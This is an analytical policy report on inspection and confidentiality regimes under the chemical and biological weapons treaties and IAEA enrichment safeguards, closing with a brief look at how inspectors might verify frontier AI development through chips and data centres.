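Random visits could be a strong deterrent or a very weak one, depending on how many sites share the quota. Suppose a government uses a declared vaccine plant to grow a weapon agent on some nights. Under Sweden's plan, a plant in the bloc of 500 sites has a 2 per cent chance of a random visit each year. If inspectors would recognise the violation half the time, the chance of discovery is 1 per cent a year and less than 10 per cent over a decade. In the bloc of 20 sites, the chance of discovery is 25 per cent a year and about 94 per cent over a decade.

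These figures depend on the evidence still being there when the inspectors arrive. The 2001 draft gave two weeks' notice of a visit, and the 2004 experts suggested one week. The CWC gives 48 hours for Schedule 2 sites. An OPCW visit to a Syrian military base in January 2026 shows how evidence can disappear during a delay. Inspectors had known since August that the base held 75 undeclared cylinders, but the two sides postponed the visit because the area was unsafe. The OPCW advised Syria's new government, which had promised to cooperate, to keep the cylinders in place. When the team arrived, Syrian officials said the cylinders were gone and claimed not to know where. The next day the officials said the cylinders had left the base five weeks earlier, reportedly for destruction at a local scrapyard.

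A clarification visit would probably miss a careful violator, though it would catch a careless one. A vaccine plant can declare its fermenters and products accurately and leave out only what it does with them at night, so nothing on the form looks wrong. Clarification visits work better when somebody can compare the declaration with outside information, such as import records for growth medium.

Inspectors can make a challenge inspection of the plant only if another government already suspects it. CSIS notes that the Soviet Union and Iraq both hid weapons programmes behind commercial activity, and that treaty monitoring exposed neither. If a defector provided a tip, the red-light rule would get inspectors in quickly. Under PhRMA's rule, the accuser would have to convince 39 governments, perhaps by showing them evidence that could identify the defector. The red-light rule seems clearly better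 in this case, with random visits as a modest addition.

### A rival state that wants to harass a firm

Random visits best protect an innocent plant from a hostile government that wants to embarrass its owner or look for secrets, because they are the only kind of compulsory visit that such a government cannot aim at a particular company. This counts against PhRMA's position, which ruled out random visits.

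Clarification visits are the easiest to abuse. Honest declarations contain mistakes, especially in the first years, so a rival could nearly always find something to query. PhRMA feared that a government might do this in retaliation for a challenge inspection on its own territory. The American proposal limited such visits to a "reasonable number", which would reduce harassment but not prevent it. A better safeguard would be to let governments submit questions but have the inspectorate's staff decide whether to visit, since they have less reason to target a particular company. That goes further than Britain's proposal and would face the same objection about neutrality.

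No government has tried to abuse the CWC's red-light procedure for challenge inspections, even though a rival could force an inspection if only 11 council members abstained. The accused state could retaliate in kind, and the council can consider making an abusive accuser pay some of the cost. But governments have not used the procedure against real suspects either, so its record shows that abuse is rare but not that the procedure works.

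Dando thought a hostile request against a firm in a well-regulated country would fail before any vote. The two governments would have to consult first where possible, and the accused government could produce years of records from its own drug regulator. This argument is convincing for an American or British company, but less so for one in a country with a weak regulator, where an innocent firm might have little evidence to offer.

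A green light would stop most frivolous requests, but an accusation can do harm even without an inspection. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of using a plane to spread an insect that destroys fruit crops. The United States replied that the plane had released smoke to signal its position to an airliner. Formal consultations among BWC members that August were inconclusive, and no inspectors ever went. A government can live with an unresolved accusation like that, but a drug company might prefer an inspection if it could control what the inspectors saw.

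## Managed access: what inspectors may see on site

Managed access gives the host some control over what inspectors see. The two sides negotiate the limits, and the host must try to answer by other means any question those limits leave open. Tucker explains that managers might turn off computers, lock up documents, drape cloth over sensitive equipment and specify where inspectors may take samples. Negotiators put rules nearly identical to those of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) into the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC).

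### One inspection, from notice to departure

*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, sets out the procedure in detail. No state had requested a challenge inspection by October 2025, so the example here is invented. A government suspects that an undeclared factory in another country is making an ingredient of nerve agent.

The accused government learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country, and the remaining deadlines run from their arrival. The team may not include citizens of the accused or accusing state. The accusing state can send an observer, who sees only as much of the site as the accused government allows, but the inspectors keep the observer informed of their findings.

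| Hours after arrival | What must have happened by then |
|---|---|
| 12 | The host government has begun recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | It has accepted the boundary that the accuser drew around the site, or proposed a wider one |
| 36 | The inspectors have reached the boundary |
| 108 | The inspectors have gone inside |

The long gap before entry allows up to 72 hours to argue about the boundary. Including the 12 hours' notice, the factory could have five days to prepare. A plant declared as a maker of scheduled chemicals would have less than two days, because the team must reach it within 24 hours and the opening briefing may last no more than three hours.

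While they wait, inspectors can watch the exits, examine departing lorries and take samples of air and soil just outside the boundary. They may not search people or private cars. This restriction matters little for chemical weapons, but a militarily useful amount of a biological agent would fit in the boot of a car.

At the briefing, managers can point out areas, documents and equipment they consider sensitive and irrelevant to the inspection. The inspectors then draw up a plan and should start with the least intrusive methods that will work. If they want to see a reactor hall with a valuable control system, for example, the host may remove papers from the offices, cover the equipment, log off the computers and switch off the displays. In exceptional cases, the host may admit only individual inspectors to a particular area.

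The host can also limit how many rooms inspectors enter, provided the inspectors choose which ones. Suppose a site has 40 similar laboratories and the two sides agree that inspectors may enter ten. If a violator uses one laboratory, the inspectors have a 25 per cent chance of picking it, and if it uses four, they have about a 70 per cent chance of picking at least one. The host keeps 30 laboratories private without knowing in advance which 30.

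In return for these protections, the host government must allow "the greatest degree of access" that its constitutional rules on property and searches permit. It may take measures to protect national security, but not to hide a violation. If it covers an object or closes a room, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show that the object or room has nothing to do with the accusation. The annex suggests lifting part of a cover, or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. In the reactor hall, managers might keep the control panel covered but leave the pipes visible and produce purchase records for the raw materials.

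The inspection may last 84 hours unless the host agrees to more. The annex does not define "reasonable", and inspectors cannot force entry. They can report how much access and cooperation they received, and whether it was enough for them to do their job. An honest company therefore has a reason to be open, since otherwise the report will leave it under suspicion, but a violator may well prefer being reported for poor cooperation to being found out.

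### Closed zones

In September 1997 Pakistan attacked managed access in the BWC talks and proposed "negotiated access" instead. The name is confusing because managed access also involves negotiation. Pakistan wanted restricted zones that inspectors could not enter at all, and cited the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty as a precedent. China and Russia also asked for tighter limits.

Under managed access, inspectors and the company discuss how much of a locked room the inspectors may see, and they may settle on a look from the doorway. Pakistan's zones would have kept inspectors out. Some companies might have liked that certainty, but a violator would have put the forbidden work inside a zone. The nuclear-test precedent also fits poorly, because a nuclear explosion shakes the ground and can leave traces far from any closed building, while a fermenter growing anthrax may do neither.

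The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better way to give companies certainty. A facility agreement can specify in advance which areas inspectors may enter. During a challenge inspection, the team can move freely within the agreed limits and must negotiate access to anything beyond them. The company knows what to expect on most visits, but no part of the site is permanently closed to inspectors.

### Who decides what is secret

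The CWC lets the inspected state, not the company, decide whether to cover equipment and withhold papers. A government official could therefore show inspectors something that the company wanted to hide. In August 2000 Klotz and colleagues, writing for both PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), proposed that US legislation implementing the BWC protocol should let the managers of private sites make all decisions about managed access, within the limits set by the Constitution and national security.

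Their main reason was that a site's managers know which information is confidential, what they can safely share and how else they might answer a question, while an escort from the State Department would have to guess. They also argued that the rule fitted the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches.

The two groups also wanted companies involved before a visit. The owner of a private site and the government would both have to approve any declaration about the site, with a procedure for settling disagreements. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification*, states already receive each proposed inspector's name, nationality and qualifications, and say whether they accept that person. Under the joint proposal, the government would publish the names and invite comments, including from companies, before it replied.

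The objection to PhRMA's earlier demand for the final say also applies to the joint proposal, since a violator would make these decisions too. But the objection is weaker here, because the proposal kept the duty to make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors by other means.

If a government is running the weapons programme, its officials and the site's managers are on the same side, so it makes little difference which of them refuses access. The joint proposal removes a real safeguard only when a company is deceiving its own government, because an honest official could no longer overrule the manager. Even then, the government could investigate the company under its criminal law. On balance, the proposal seems a reasonable concession to industry, as long as inspectors can report that a manager's answers did not satisfy them.

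### The plan that industry experts drew up

The most detailed plan for such an inspection at a drug or biotechnology plant came from industry experts CSIS convened in 2004. Two of them had also inspected suspected weapons sites in Iraq. They thought the 2001 draft of the BWC protocol required too much paperwork and allowed too little inspection.

| | 2001 draft protocol | 2004 experts' plan |
|---|---|---|
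| Information declared in advance | Extensive | Minimal |
| Notice | Two weeks | One week |
| Inspectors | 4 | 6 to 8 |
| Time on site | 2 days | About 5 days, or more if needed |
| First activity | Three-hour briefing by the host | Reading documents for the tour |
| First tour | 2 hours | At least one day |

The draft allowed eight inspector-days for a visit, while the experts wanted 30 to 40. They also wanted inspectors with at least eight to ten years of relevant experience and training in auditing and interviewing. A typical team might include a former company vice-president, an industrial microbiologist and an engineer who understood ventilation systems.

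The team would begin with public information, such as the company's patents and its scientists' publications, to work out what a site in that line of business should look like. On arrival, it would spend about four hours reading floor plans, equipment lists, and a log of the organisms on site. Inspectors would then tour the plant and look for anything that did not fit.

Excessive containment would be one warning sign, because safety equipment for dangerous organisms is expensive and a company working with harmless ones has little reason to buy it. The experts also suggested checking whether the site's electricity supply exceeded what its declared equipment needed. Neither sign would prove anything, since companies often build with room to grow. An inspector could ask whether staff had been maintaining the extra equipment, since maintenance would suggest that they were using it.

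Managers could cover a limited amount of equipment and black out confidential details unrelated to the treaty. They could replace the diagram of a manufacturing process with a simplified version that showed any unique step as a blank box. The experts warned companies not to black out whole pages and expected managers to explain why they had covered something.

### What records can reveal

The experts considered the document review the most important part of the visit. Purchasing, warehouse, production, sales and shipping records all contain information about what enters and leaves a plant. A violator would have to falsify all of them consistently, which the experts thought extremely difficult but not impossible. Some of the experts expected a weapons programme to keep fairly good records of its own, because its scientists would need to repeat what had worked.

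The best example of what an audit can find is the 17 tons of growth medium that Iraq could not account for. Auditors can compare the amounts going in and out for the nutrients that feed bacteria, though not for the bacteria themselves. Common laboratory broths use about 30 grams of powder per litre, so 17 tons would make more than 500,000 litres, far too much to dismiss as a clerical error.

A company could protect much of its recipe during such an audit, for example by blacking out the exact composition of a medium but leaving visible the weights bought, used and thrown away. Iraq had much less freedom to withhold documents, because the UN Security Council had imposed the inspections after a war. The case therefore shows how useful records can be, but not how well an audit would work if the host could redact them.

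The experts also thought that inspectors should be suspicious of perfect records, since no plant runs without mistakes. This is sensible, but in the American practice inspections of the 1990s, errors in honest declarations looked deliberate. If both mistakes and their absence can count against a company, much depends on the inspectors' judgement, which is a good reason to hire people who have run such plants.

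Interviews would provide a further check. Different inspectors might ask an employee the same question up to three times and compare the answers, a method borrowed from Israeli airport security. They would also notice if technicians could not describe their own jobs. UN inspectors in Iraq used interviews similarly to find flaws in officials' cover stories. A senior manager could sit in to keep the questions relevant, though the experts hoped companies would not send a lawyer.

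If doubts remained, inspectors could also approach former employees, contractors and neighbours, who would be free to refuse. CWC inspectors have no provision for such interviews. Companies would probably dislike this part of the plan most, because a former employee may hold a grudge, and approaching neighbours would reveal an inspection that the firm had kept quiet to avoid alarming them. The experts recognised some of these difficulties but thought off-site interviews were worth trying.

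The team would meet at least once a day to compare notes. Each inspector would note whether subjects such as waste handling, ventilation and stocks of raw materials were a concern, and the team would recheck any that were, using a different kind of evidence. For example, if purchase records suggested too much growth medium, inspectors might check the storeroom and ask production staff how much they used.

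### When a company says no

The experts described several ways a violator could abuse the rules on secrecy. Managers might claim that a visitor would contaminate the product, even though the inspectors would be wearing the same protective clothing as the staff. They might also hand over a false diagram of the pipes or waste time on safety procedures. One expert recalled a weapons site in another country where a nurse made the inspectors undress and took their temperatures before letting them in.

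If a company refused a request, the inspector would first suggest another way to get the answer. The company could redact the document or provide another with similar information. If it would not release its ventilation records, an engineer could examine the ventilation system itself. The team would tell managers exactly what seemed inconsistent, give them a chance to explain and, if necessary, raise the matter with more senior people.

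The final report would list any unresolved questions, and the company would have 30 days to say how it would resolve them. If it did not reply, it could expect another routine visit or, in a serious case, a challenge inspection. These steps are a fairly good answer to the objection that a violator would decide what was secret. A violator could still withhold information, but each refusal would lead to another request and eventually a written record. An honest firm would have several chances to find an acceptable answer.

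The plan protects commercial secrets less well. The experts expected skilled inspectors to uncover a company's trade secrets during the document review, and agreed that a team unable to do so would be "the wrong inspectors". Redaction would hide exact figures and ingredients, but inspectors with decades in the industry could infer a good deal from the rest. The company would then depend on confidentiality agreements and on its right to vet inspectors for links with competitors.

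### Why insiders wanted longer inspections

Industry veterans asked for more inspectors and more days because they worried about an inconclusive result. After two days, a team might report that a plant was capable of making biological weapons but that it could not establish whether the plant was doing so. Nearly any vaccine factory fits that description, and such a report would seriously harm an innocent company. The veterans wanted inspectors to stay until they had no questions left. They considered two days superficial and two weeks excessive, and settled on five days.

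The reasoning is sound if the extra time mostly removes false suspicions. In the earlier example of 1,000 sites with one violator, inspectors wrongly flagged 20 lawful companies. If longer visits reduced that number to one, 19 firms would be spared an investigation, and any remaining flag would be much more likely to point to a real violation. But the experts hope for too much when they expect to give deserving companies a clean bill of health, because a plant could change its activities soon after the inspectors left.

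Longer visits also give inspectors more time to learn secrets. The hypothetical firm with one valuable secret worried about this far more than about false suspicion. The experts tried to avoid this trade-off by controlling who the inspectors were and what they saw, instead of how long they stayed. Whether that would satisfy such a firm depends on how well the controls work, which nobody has measured.

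To reassure companies, the experts compared their proposed trial inspections with those of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They found 16 similarities and only two ways in which the trials would be more demanding. FDA teams usually have two people and stay for two or three days, whereas a trial delegation could include ten or more people, counting government escorts and observers, and stay for five days.

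In most other respects, the FDA demands more access than a trial inspection does. It does not let companies cover equipment, it can demand any document in the archive, and companies have no say in which inspectors it sends. In a trial inspection, managers could close sensitive areas, help choose the inspectors, and limit the search to one year of records, or at most three.

This comparison is somewhat flattering, because the experts had softened the trials to attract volunteers. In a real inspection, the document review would automatically go back three years, and further if questions remained. Hosting a trial also wouldn't earn a company anything like FDA approval. James Poupard, one of the experts, said a host would have "nothing to gain and everything to lose".

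The scheme was untested. The experts called it a hypothesis and asked for trials to find out whether it worked. The first trial would cover a single product at a cooperative factory. Later trials would include planted evidence and managers who deliberately refused access.

Leaving planted evidence until the later trials made sense for winning companies over, but it meant the early trials could measure only how often inspectors suspected innocent plants, and the later ones would have to measure how often they caught a violator. Without either measurement, the plan is useful mainly as a sign of what some people in the industry believed their companies could tolerate.

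### Halls full of secret centrifuges

Commercial uranium enrichment is a working example of access to sites with valuable secrets. An enrichment plant raises the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs use. Modern plants do this by passing uranium gas through rows of spinning machines called centrifuges in large cascade halls. Most customers want low-enriched uranium for power stations, but with different piping the same machines could produce highly enriched uranium, which can be used in weapons.

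Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have to check that this is not happening. But the design of a centrifuge is a commercial secret, and it would also help another country build a weapons programme. In November 1980 six holders of the technology began working on the problem with the IAEA and Euratom, Europe's nuclear inspectorate. *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984) reports that after two and a half years they settled on limited-frequency unannounced access to the centrifuge halls.

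*Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) describes inspectors' access to the centrifuge halls of a uranium enrichment plant. Inspectors typically enter a hall 4 to 14 times a year, within about two hours of telling the national authorities. They look for unreported equipment that could feed in or remove uranium, and for changes in how the centrifuges are connected. They can measure radiation from the pipes to check whether the gas inside is too highly enriched, and may also wipe surfaces for traces of such material.

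The inspectors do not need to see the rotors, bearings or other internal parts of a centrifuge, which stay inside a casing. To spot changes in the piping, they compare the hall with reference photographs. The photographs are also sensitive, so they normally stay at the plant in a container sealed by both the IAEA and the national authorities. Neither side can open it without the other noticing.

Operators still generally do not allow video cameras in the halls, and they seldom let inspectors sample the gas there, even though the IAEA's criteria provide for it. Under this form of managed access, inspectors get similar information by taking samples elsewhere or relying on the surface wipes.

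The IAEA's newer agreements allow broader visits and use the term "managed access". Operators must say in advance what they want to protect and why. If they conceal so much that inspectors cannot reach a conclusion, the matter may go to the IAEA's Board of Governors. In its agreement with the UK, the IAEA also promises to keep the frequency and intensity of these activities to the minimum needed for their purpose (UK Government, 2024).

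The frequency of visits is the most striking difference from the plans for biology. Dando's figures implied one visit to a declared biological site every 20 to 40 years. A firm that could tolerate a one in 300 risk of a leak each year could accept 14 visits a year only if the risk per visit were about one in 4,200. Enrichment companies may accept so many visits partly because they have little choice under their governments' treaty obligations. But they would also find the visits much harder to accept if each one exposed the inside of a centrifuge.

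The precedent is encouraging because the owners of the technology helped design the access, and inspectors were still using it more than 25 years later. Its long use doesn't prove that it would catch every violation or that no secret has leaked. The precedent also comes from nuclear monitoring, the easiest of the three fields. Will Carpenter, who had represented the American chemical industry in the CWC talks and took part in the 2004 project, rated the difficulty of monitoring nuclear treaties at 1, chemical treaties at 10 to 100, and biological treaties at 100 to 1,000.

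The main reason for caution in applying the centrifuge model to drug plants is that a centrifuge hall separates secrets from evidence unusually well. Inspectors can check the pipes outside a centrifuge's casing for signs of a violation without seeing the secrets inside it. In a drug plant, the same production record may show both that a batch was lawful and how the company made it.

Companies could build some of this separation into new plants. Durst and colleagues advise designers of enrichment plants to colour-code the pipes, avoid hidden basements and shield displays that show sensitive operating conditions. A drug company could similarly enclose a valuable process step and leave its inputs and outputs visible, as in the 2004 experts' diagram with a blank box. Existing plants would be harder to adapt, and an inspector who asked what came out of an enclosed step would still need some explanation.

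## Legal protection for what inspectors learn

Inspectors will learn some of a company's secrets even when managers limit what they see on site. Rules on collection limit what inspectors may ask for, copy and take away, while rules on use limit what the inspectors, their employer and other governments may do with the information afterwards. A company can largely check whether inspectors follow the collection rules, because its staff are in the room, but it has to trust outsiders to follow the rules on use.

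### The Confidentiality Annex, step by step

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) protects confidential information through a binding annex. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* first limits what inspectors may collect. They may request only what they need for their task, and they may not record anything they happen to notice that is unrelated to compliance. Photographs, plans and other papers needed only for inspecting one plant can be kept locked up there.

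Information that leaves the plant counts as confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the OPCW's Director-General thinks its release could do harm. The supplying state also chooses the level of protection. The OPCW's confidentiality policy (2017) defines three levels by the damage that disclosure could cause.

| Level | Damage from disclosure | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to a state or company | General reports on verification, routine confidential letters |
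| Protected | Substantial | Inspection reports, unpublished details of production processes |
| Highly Protected | Serious | Samples, process flow diagrams, lists of customers and the quantities they bought |

The company's government assigns the confidentiality labels, so an official who doesn't recognise a trade secret may give it too low a label. Tanzman and Kellman (2000), in *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration*, advise governments to set up a formal system for marking business secrets and to penalise officials who disclose them. They expect companies to report more willingly under such a law.

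OPCW staff may see confidential material only if they need it for their work, and their job descriptions state what they may see. A government receives at least 30 days' notice before an OPCW employee gets access to confidential information about its territory. For inspectors, the notice of their proposed appointment meets this requirement. Where possible, the OPCW stores files in a form that does not identify the plant.

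Every employee also signs a secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the five years after it. The annex separately forbids staff to disclose what they learned, with no time limit after they leave.

If there are signs of a breach, or if a member state alleges one, the Director-General must investigate. Serving staff face disciplinary measures. Former staff can be censured in writing, banned from working for the OPCW again, or stripped of financial entitlements such as their provident fund. In a serious case, the Director-General may also waive the person's immunity from national courts, but under the policy only if investigators have identified the individual responsible and established that the breach caused damage.

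The Confidentiality Commission, a panel of 20 experts with four from each region of the world, hears disputes between a state and the OPCW or between two states. It tries mediation first and, if that fails, makes non-binding recommendations. It can issue a binding ruling only if the dispute is between two states and both agree to one. A company cannot bring a case, so it must persuade its government to bring one.

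### The record since 1997

The Confidentiality Commission had no disputes to mediate in its first 19 years, according to the OPCW (2016). It practices on invented cases. *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (Melono, 2024) describes that year's exercise in conciliation and arbitration but mentions no real dispute.

The OPCW had completed 4,891 industry inspections by August 2025. If no formal dispute has arisen since 2016 either, that would statistically suggest that fewer than about one inspection in 1,600 leads to one. The rate of leaks could be higher, because a company may not notice a theft, or its government may prefer to settle the matter quietly.

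The best-documented breach followed a 2018 OPCW investigation of a suspected wartime chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma. In May 2019, an outside group's website published an engineering assessment by an OPCW inspector who had played a minor part in the investigation. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) found that he had given university professors a USB drive containing Highly Protected material and had shown his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. A second inspector had continued to discuss confidential details with staff after leaving the organisation.

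The OPCW called these breaches deliberate and serious. Russian and Syrian supporters hailed the two men as whistle-blowers, according to the news report *Chemical weapons agency employees leaked information, inquiry finds*. The Courage Foundation's *Additional Background Information Regarding the OPCW FFM Investigation* argues that the scientific objections to the official findings remain unresolved. Whoever is right about Douma, the case shows that an experienced inspector could take out the most sensitive class of material on a memory stick. In May 2018, three months before the inspector approached the professors, the OPCW's deputy head assured member states that their information was "fully protected at all times" (OPCW, 2018). The OPCW responded to the breach with compulsory training and yearly signed statements from staff.

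The system has officially kept some secrets for decades. In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) still refers to one former possessor of chemical weapons only as "a State Party", because that government asked for its name to be classified as Highly Protected. The label binds the OPCW's staff, but outside experts widely identify the country as South Korea.

### What American law adds

The US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and before the treaty was finished, lawyers were asking whether foreign inspectors could lawfully enter a private plant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court had ruled that workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant if the owner refused them entry. They could get one without suspecting the owner of wrongdoing if they showed that they had chosen the site under a neutral plan.

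Congress built on this distinction in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. A company may refuse an inspection for any reason or none, and officials then need a warrant. For a routine inspection, this is an administrative warrant, which does not require suspicion. For a challenge inspection, it is a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause. PhRMA proposed requiring probable cause before every challenge inspection under the biological protocol, whereas under the American law a judge applies that test only if the company refuses entry.

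The act also limits how the US government can use an inspection. It exempts companies' confidential information from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. An FBI agent must accompany each foreign team, but employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not. Excluding these employees partly addresses companies' fear that an arms control inspection will lead to a fine for an unrelated violation, although their agencies can still carry out their own inspections.

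The Senate added financial pressure through one of the 28 conditions it attached when it approved the treaty in 1997. If an OPCW employee wilfully discloses an American company's secret and causes a loss, the Director-General has about nine months to waive that person's immunity. Otherwise, the United States must withhold half of its yearly contribution to the OPCW's regular budget. Few other members pay enough for such a threat to have much effect.

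### Exemptions that other states can copy

Another Senate condition forbids sending any sample collected in the United States to a laboratory abroad. A sample may reveal a catalyst or an impurity that helps a competitor reconstruct the process, and the company loses control of the sample once it leaves the country. The 1998 act goes further and lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, a right the convention does not give states.

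Arms control specialists object that other governments can pass the same laws. A state that was making weapons could then insist that its samples be tested within its borders, or cite national security to keep inspectors out, and the United States would find it hard to complain.

Supporters reply that the Senate would not have approved the treaty without these concessions. This is plausible, because the vote only narrowly exceeded the required two-thirds. But senators removed five other proposed conditions before the final vote, including one that would have required the president to reject inspectors from certain hostile countries, and still approved the treaty. Supporters could therefore refuse some demands without losing the vote, and the outcome does not show which of the remaining 28 conditions were essential.

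The ban on exporting samples seems tolerable if OPCW chemists can analyze them on site with their own equipment, or if the country has an OPCW-approved laboratory. The president's power of refusal is much harder to defend, because inspectors would then have no other way to answer their question. There has been no real challenge inspection, so nobody knows how a president would use this power.

### Who pays for a leak

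Under the annex, the OPCW is not liable for breaches of confidentiality by its staff, and the 2017 policy leaves any compensation to member states. The company therefore bears the loss unless national law provides otherwise.

The OPCW's immunity prevents a court from ordering it to pay compensation, but its members could still set up a fund. Suppose that one inspection in 10,000 leaked a secret worth $50 million. With 241 inspections a year, the expected cost would be about $1.2 million a year, or $5,000 per inspection. The leak rate and the loss are invented, but governments could afford a sum of this size. But a single claim for $500 million would use up about 400 years of contributions, so the fund would need a cap on payouts, and the firms with the most to lose would remain partly exposed.

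In the United States, the 1998 act lets a company sue the federal government for trade secrets taken by OPCW inspectors. The Supreme Court had already held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, which the government may not take without compensation. The company must give a year's notice before suing, during which officials seek redress through diplomacy. If the government has to pay, it can try to recover the money from those responsible. The act also provides for sanctions against foreign companies and governments involved in the theft.

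Compensating firms for leaks is a fair way to divide the risk, because the public gains from the treaty and the firm did not choose to join it. But compensation persuades a firm only if the firm expects to receive it. The hypothetical firm with one secret expected to lose $5 million a year from leaks and could accept a loss of at most $1.65 million, so compensation would have to cover about two-thirds of its expected losses before it would agree to inspections. If the firm could prove its case after only one leak in ten, even full compensation for those leaks would reduce its expected loss only to $4.5 million a year.

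### An inspector who joins a competitor

Suppose an inspector spends a week in a plant, leaves the OPCW a year later and goes to work for a rival manufacturer. Neither the annex nor the OPCW's list of sanctions for former staff prohibits the job. The inspector is forbidden to disclose the plant's secrets, but the OPCW is unlikely to find out what he says in a private meeting.

Carnahan warned in *Chemical Arms Control, Trade Secrets, and the Constitution* (1991), before the treaty existed, that penalties tied to employment would not deter espionage if the reward was high enough. Suppose a rival firm pays an inspector $500,000, and the OPCW's sanctions would cost him $200,000. He comes out $300,000 ahead even if he is certain to be caught. If he also faced a criminal sentence that he would pay $2 million to avoid, he would lose on average if the chance of punishment exceeded about 23 per cent.

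Carnahan therefore wanted the OPCW to adopt a clear policy of waiving immunity whenever a state presented credible evidence of industrial espionage. He recognized that a government could fabricate evidence against an inspector who was too thorough, and that inspectors who feared prosecution would search less carefully. The OPCW's requirement of an identified culprit and actual damage protects honest inspectors better than his proposal would, but it makes prosecution less likely.

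Vetting helps only with conflicts of interest that already exist. Governments can object to a proposed inspector who has worked for a competitor, but they can't know where the person will work next. People also move in and out of the inspectorate. Both men in the Douma case had left the OPCW years earlier and later returned. A two- or three-year ban on inspectors joining a direct competitor of a company they inspected would help. It would need to be narrow or come with pay, because the OPCW recruits people with industrial experience and many will want to return to industry.

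A five-year secrecy agreement is also short when a company may use the same process for decades. The annex's duty of silence has no time limit, so it formally still applies after the agreement ends. But under the OPCW's policy, officials review the signed agreement, among other documents, for possible use in court, so a longer term would give the company firmer protection.

### A government that reads its rivals' declarations

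Governments can read other countries' declarations without spying, because the annex requires the OPCW to routinely give members the data they need to be assured of each other's compliance. This includes initial and annual declarations, within limits set by the treaty's rules on verification. Classifying a document doesn't prevent this, since classification affects how carefully recipients must handle it, not who is entitled to it under the treaty.

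Recipients must treat the material as confidential and use it only for purposes connected with the convention. A government that passed a production forecast to its national chemical company would break this rule. The OPCW can ask the government how it handled the information and which individuals received it. If an investigation implicates the government, the Director-General can take the matter to the Executive Council. The OPCW also calls on the offending state, in its confidentiality policy, to take appropriate legal action itself, but a state that ordered the breach is unlikely to prosecute its own officials.

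The risk of a leak grows with the number of governments that hold the information. The convention has 193 members, so as many as 192 foreign governments might hold the same declaration. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 17 per cent. The real risk is probably lower, since many governments have no reason to read about a particular plant. Even so, no plausible rule on how governments may use the information could make it safe to put a valuable secret in a declaration. Declaration forms protect companies better if they ask for ranges instead of exact quantities and leave out process details.

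### A leak that nobody can trace

Two years after an inspection, a company learns that a foreign competitor has started using its secret process. An inspector, a former employee or a supplier may have sold it, or the competitor may have worked it out on its own.

The Douma inquiry shows how hard it is to identify the source of a leak. The investigators knew which document had leaked and who had written it. They interviewed 29 people, searched email records and examined the USB drive. The two inspectors refused to cooperate. After about seven months, the investigators still lacked the evidence to say who had given the document to the website. A company would usually start with less information, because a competitor who buys a secret does not publish it.

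Without a named culprit, the OPCW's own procedure fails because there is nobody to discipline and the conditions for waiving immunity are not met. The American law works better because it shifts the burden of proof. Once the company makes an initial case that someone from the OPCW took or disclosed its information, the US government must disprove it. The court considers, among other things, how valuable the information was and whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection, so the company may be able to win on circumstantial evidence.

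This rule could also reward a company whose own employee sold the secret, or one that exaggerates the secret's value. A signed record of which rooms the inspectors entered and which documents they read would help the court in either case. An honest company could use it to show that the inspectors had access to the secret, and the government could use it to defeat a claim about a process the inspectors never saw.

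### What a firm can rely on

A company can rely most on the limits it enforces itself. It can black out irrelevant details, keep process diagrams on site and insist that inspectors' notes cover only what is relevant to the treaty. Negotiators agreed in a 1989 draft that the most sensitive information, such as plant blueprints, should not leave the premises, and the final system kept this rule. Keeping documents on site prevents them from leaking from The Hague, though inspectors may still remember what they read.

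The OPCW's promises about how it will use what inspectors learn deserve moderate trust, because its rules are detailed and there was no known dispute over a company's secrets up to 2016. The seven American companies in the GAO's study also believed that they had kept their secrets. The ICCA's continued support for the treaty in 2008 also suggests that secrets were protected, since companies that had lost valuable processes to inspectors would probably have pressed their association to take a different position.

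A firm can count on compensation only where national law provides it, as in the United States. Elsewhere it would need its government to take up the case, find the person responsible and decide to pay. This matters little to a plant that makes a commodity by a well-known process, but a firm that depends on a single secret has good reason to ask for a compensation law before it agrees to let inspectors in.

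## What an inspection of AI development would examine

Inspectors could examine a frontier developer's chips, large training runs, finished models or research. The choice matters because the developer's value lies in a few secrets.

| Object | What a developer would declare | What a violation would look like | Secrets close by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Location, type and number of chips | A hidden site, or chips missing from a declared one | Total capacity, design of the cluster, military customers |
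| Large training runs | Planned size, and perhaps code and data | A run over the limit, or larger than declared | The training method |
| Finished models | Which model is in use, and its test results | Releasing an untested model, or a different one from the model tested | Model weights |
| Research | Research plans, or a statement that no banned work is under way | Banned experiments, perhaps on a handful of chips | Ideas that no product uses yet |

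### Chips and data centres

Most proposals begin with chips because inspectors can count them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out that AI depends on chips, data and algorithms (the methods that turn data into a model), and that only chips are physical objects. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. This would need no new technology. They also suggest tracking chips from the factory, since few companies can make advanced ones, instead of relying on finding secret data centres.

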